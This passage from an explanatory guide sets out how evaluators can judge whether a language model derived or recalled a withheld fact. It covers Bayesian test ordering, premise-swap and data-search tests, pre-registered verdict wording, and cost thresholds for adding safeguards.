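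The calculation also leaves out mixed causes, such as when the model half-remembers a sentence about Bartlett and relies on it because the chemistry supports it. Evaluators can add this mixture as a fourth explanation. If they move 0.1 of the prior from recall to the mixture and give it likelihoods of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, its posterior is 0.11 and the posterior for derivation falls to 0.77. Leaving out a mixture makes the remaining explanations look more certain than they are.

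Developers can replace guessed likelihoods with measured ones by running the same tests on invented facts planted in the training data, some stated outright and others only implied. If the model followed the premise swap for 4 of 40 stated facts, the likelihood of that result under recall would be about 0.1, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.24. The invented facts should be about as hard to derive as the xenon fact, or the measured rates won't apply to it.

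### An order for the tests

Evaluators should usually begin with the tests that take the least work and can end the inquiry soonest. If a file attached to the question contained the answer, they don't need to search billions of documents for a statement of the fact.

| Test | Who can run it | Result that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full prompt, attached files and tool logs | Anyone with the transcript | The answer is already there |
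| Repeat the question with neutral wording and no tools | Outsiders who can query the model | The answer disappears |
| Swap the premises, using real and invented names | Outsiders who can query the model | The answer ignores the premises |
| Ask for incidental details and cut-off passages | Outsiders who can query the model | The model supplies details that it could only have read |
| Resample the trace, retrain on related facts or change internal steps | Evaluators with the model's weights | The answer doesn't depend on the reasoning |
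| Search the pretraining and post-training data | Developers with the data | A passage states the fact |
| Train matching models without the statements | Developers with the data and enough computing power | The answer disappears, or stays |

Access to the weights, the model's trained parameters, lets evaluators run and alter the model themselves. Evaluators can do some of the tests in that row without the weights if the company lets outsiders edit the reasoning trace or pay for further training. Developers don't have to follow the table strictly. Searching for a few names and formulas may take them less time than resampling a trace, so they could do that on the first day and leave the slower searches until later.

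Before each test, evaluators can work out how much its result could change their conclusion. In the xenon example, the search was worth running because the earlier tests had left recall and derivation almost equally likely. Suppose a search finds a statement of the fact 90% of the time when the model recalled the fact and 5% of the time otherwise. Finding one would then have raised the probability of recall to 0.93. A third neutral prompt could not have changed that probability nearly as much.

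An outsider who runs only the first four tests can sometimes show that the prompt supplied the answer. Showing that the model derived a fact is much harder, because the outsider must rule out text they can't see. In the enzyme dispute, Mestre could use a new account with no access to his files, give Claude half-sentences from his drafts and see whether it completes them. If Claude reproduced a long passage exactly, that would be strong evidence that it was trained on the drafts. If it didn't, only Anthropic could investigate further.

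Evaluators should write down several decisions before they see any results:

- the exact fact, and which hints count as stating it
- the premises the model may use
- the prompts, the number of runs and the rule for marking an answer correct
- the names and passages they will search for, and a way of measuring what the search misses
- the priors and likelihoods
- the result that would lead to each verdict

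Researchers should also save the model version, its settings and every response, including the failures. Yang proposes reporting the success rate alongside the model's performance on paraphrases and related questions from the removed material, and its accuracy on unrelated tests. A high score on the removed material would suggest that the removal had failed. A low score on the unrelated tests would suggest that the removal had damaged the model so badly that its failure to derive the fact means little.

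If an answer has already caused a public argument, evaluators can no longer record any of this in advance. They can still write down their plan before running new tests, and they should state how they learned of the answer. An answer that someone picked from thousands because it looked like a discovery needs more scrutiny than one from a planned set of questions.

### One answer and many answers

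Evaluators can often estimate how many answers a model derived without knowing which ones they were. Suppose a filtered model states 40 withheld facts, and a set of tests labels 16 of the answers as derived. From experiments with planted facts, the evaluators know that the tests recognise 85% of derived answers and wrongly label 10% of the others as derived. The true share is then approximately

r = (s − f) / (t − f)

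where s is the share labelled as derived, t is the share of derived answers that the tests recognise and f is the share of other answers that they mislabel. Here r = (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.40, or 16 of the 40 answers.

As with the multiple-choice quiz for contamination, the errors cancel out in the total but not for single answers, and two or three of the 16 labels are probably wrong. Having so few answers also makes the estimate fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 60%. With 400 answers and the same shares, the interval would narrow to about 34% to 46%, but a single label would be no more reliable.

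Developers deciding whether filtering works for a whole subject mainly need to know what share of the withheld facts the model stated were derived. If the share is 40%, the model could probably still derive those facts after developers found and removed all the leftover text that contains them. Developers worried about one especially dangerous fact need a judgment about that fact. They could use the subject's average as a prior and adjust it for difficulty, because a fact that follows from two textbook sentences is easier to derive than one that takes ten steps.

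A striking single case is equally weak evidence of how often such cases occur. Anthropic's agents shortlisted 20 candidates from about 3,500 for closer analysis, and the public argument is about one finding. Even if Claude made that finding without help, estimating how often Claude makes such discoveries would require knowing what happened to the other candidates and how often the agents reported something that was already known or wrong.

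### Wording the verdict

A verdict should name the premises and the conditions of the test, and evaluators should be free to leave a case undecided. Five forms of wording would cover most cases:

- "The model probably derived the fact from these premises."
- "The model probably recalled the fact from training text."
- "The prompt, files or tools probably supplied the answer."
- "More than one source probably contributed", followed by the sources.
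- "Not determined", followed by the explanations that remain and the test that would best separate them.

Evaluators also need to choose the minimum posterior for using "probably". If they set it at 0.9, the xenon result of 0.85 falls short. Their verdict might then be "not determined", with this explanation: "The model gives the answer when asked a neutral question and can reason from changed ionisation energies. Our search found no statement of the fact, but we estimate that it would miss one in ten. Derivation is the most likely explanation. The best further test would be to train matching models without the fact."

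This wording separates what the model can do from what it did. Similarly, evaluators who decide that a model recalled an answer shouldn't conclude that it couldn't have derived it, because it may never have needed to.

### What each mistake costs

For a safety decision, the verdict matters mainly because it determines what developers should fix. If they mistake recall for derivation, they may stop looking for the text that the filter missed. That text stays in the training data and may teach the next model other withheld facts. If they mistake derivation for recall, they may spend months improving the filter and then release a model that can still work the fact out. The second mistake is often worse, because the developers believe they have fixed the problem.

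Evaluators can also wrongly attribute an answer to the prompt. An evaluator who finds a hint in a question may dismiss the answer and rewrite the test, even though the model would have given the same answer without the hint. If the fact is dangerous, this mistake could lead developers to release a model that will reveal it to anyone who asks. If the evaluator instead credits the model with an answer that the prompt supplied, developers might waste a training run trying to remove information the model never had.

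Developers can sometimes act before they know whether a model recalled a fact or derived it. If the model reliably states a dangerous fact in reply to a neutral question, users can get the fact from it either way. Restricting access or blocking the answer would reduce the immediate risk, and the developers could investigate the source afterwards.

The level of certainty they need depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of derivation, L the cost of leaving out a safeguard that turns out to be needed, and C the cost of adding one that isn't. Adding the safeguard has the lower expected cost when

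p > C / (C + L)

If leaving out a needed safeguard is ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary one, developers should add the safeguard whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Even the sceptic who started with a prior of 0.01 ended at 0.34, well above that level. A verdict of "not determined" can therefore justify adding a safeguard.

For a company about to announce a discovery, making a false claim may do more harm than holding back a true one. If it would do ten times as much harm, the company should wait until p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If p is 0.85, developers should already have added the safeguard, but the company should run another test before announcing that its model derived the result.
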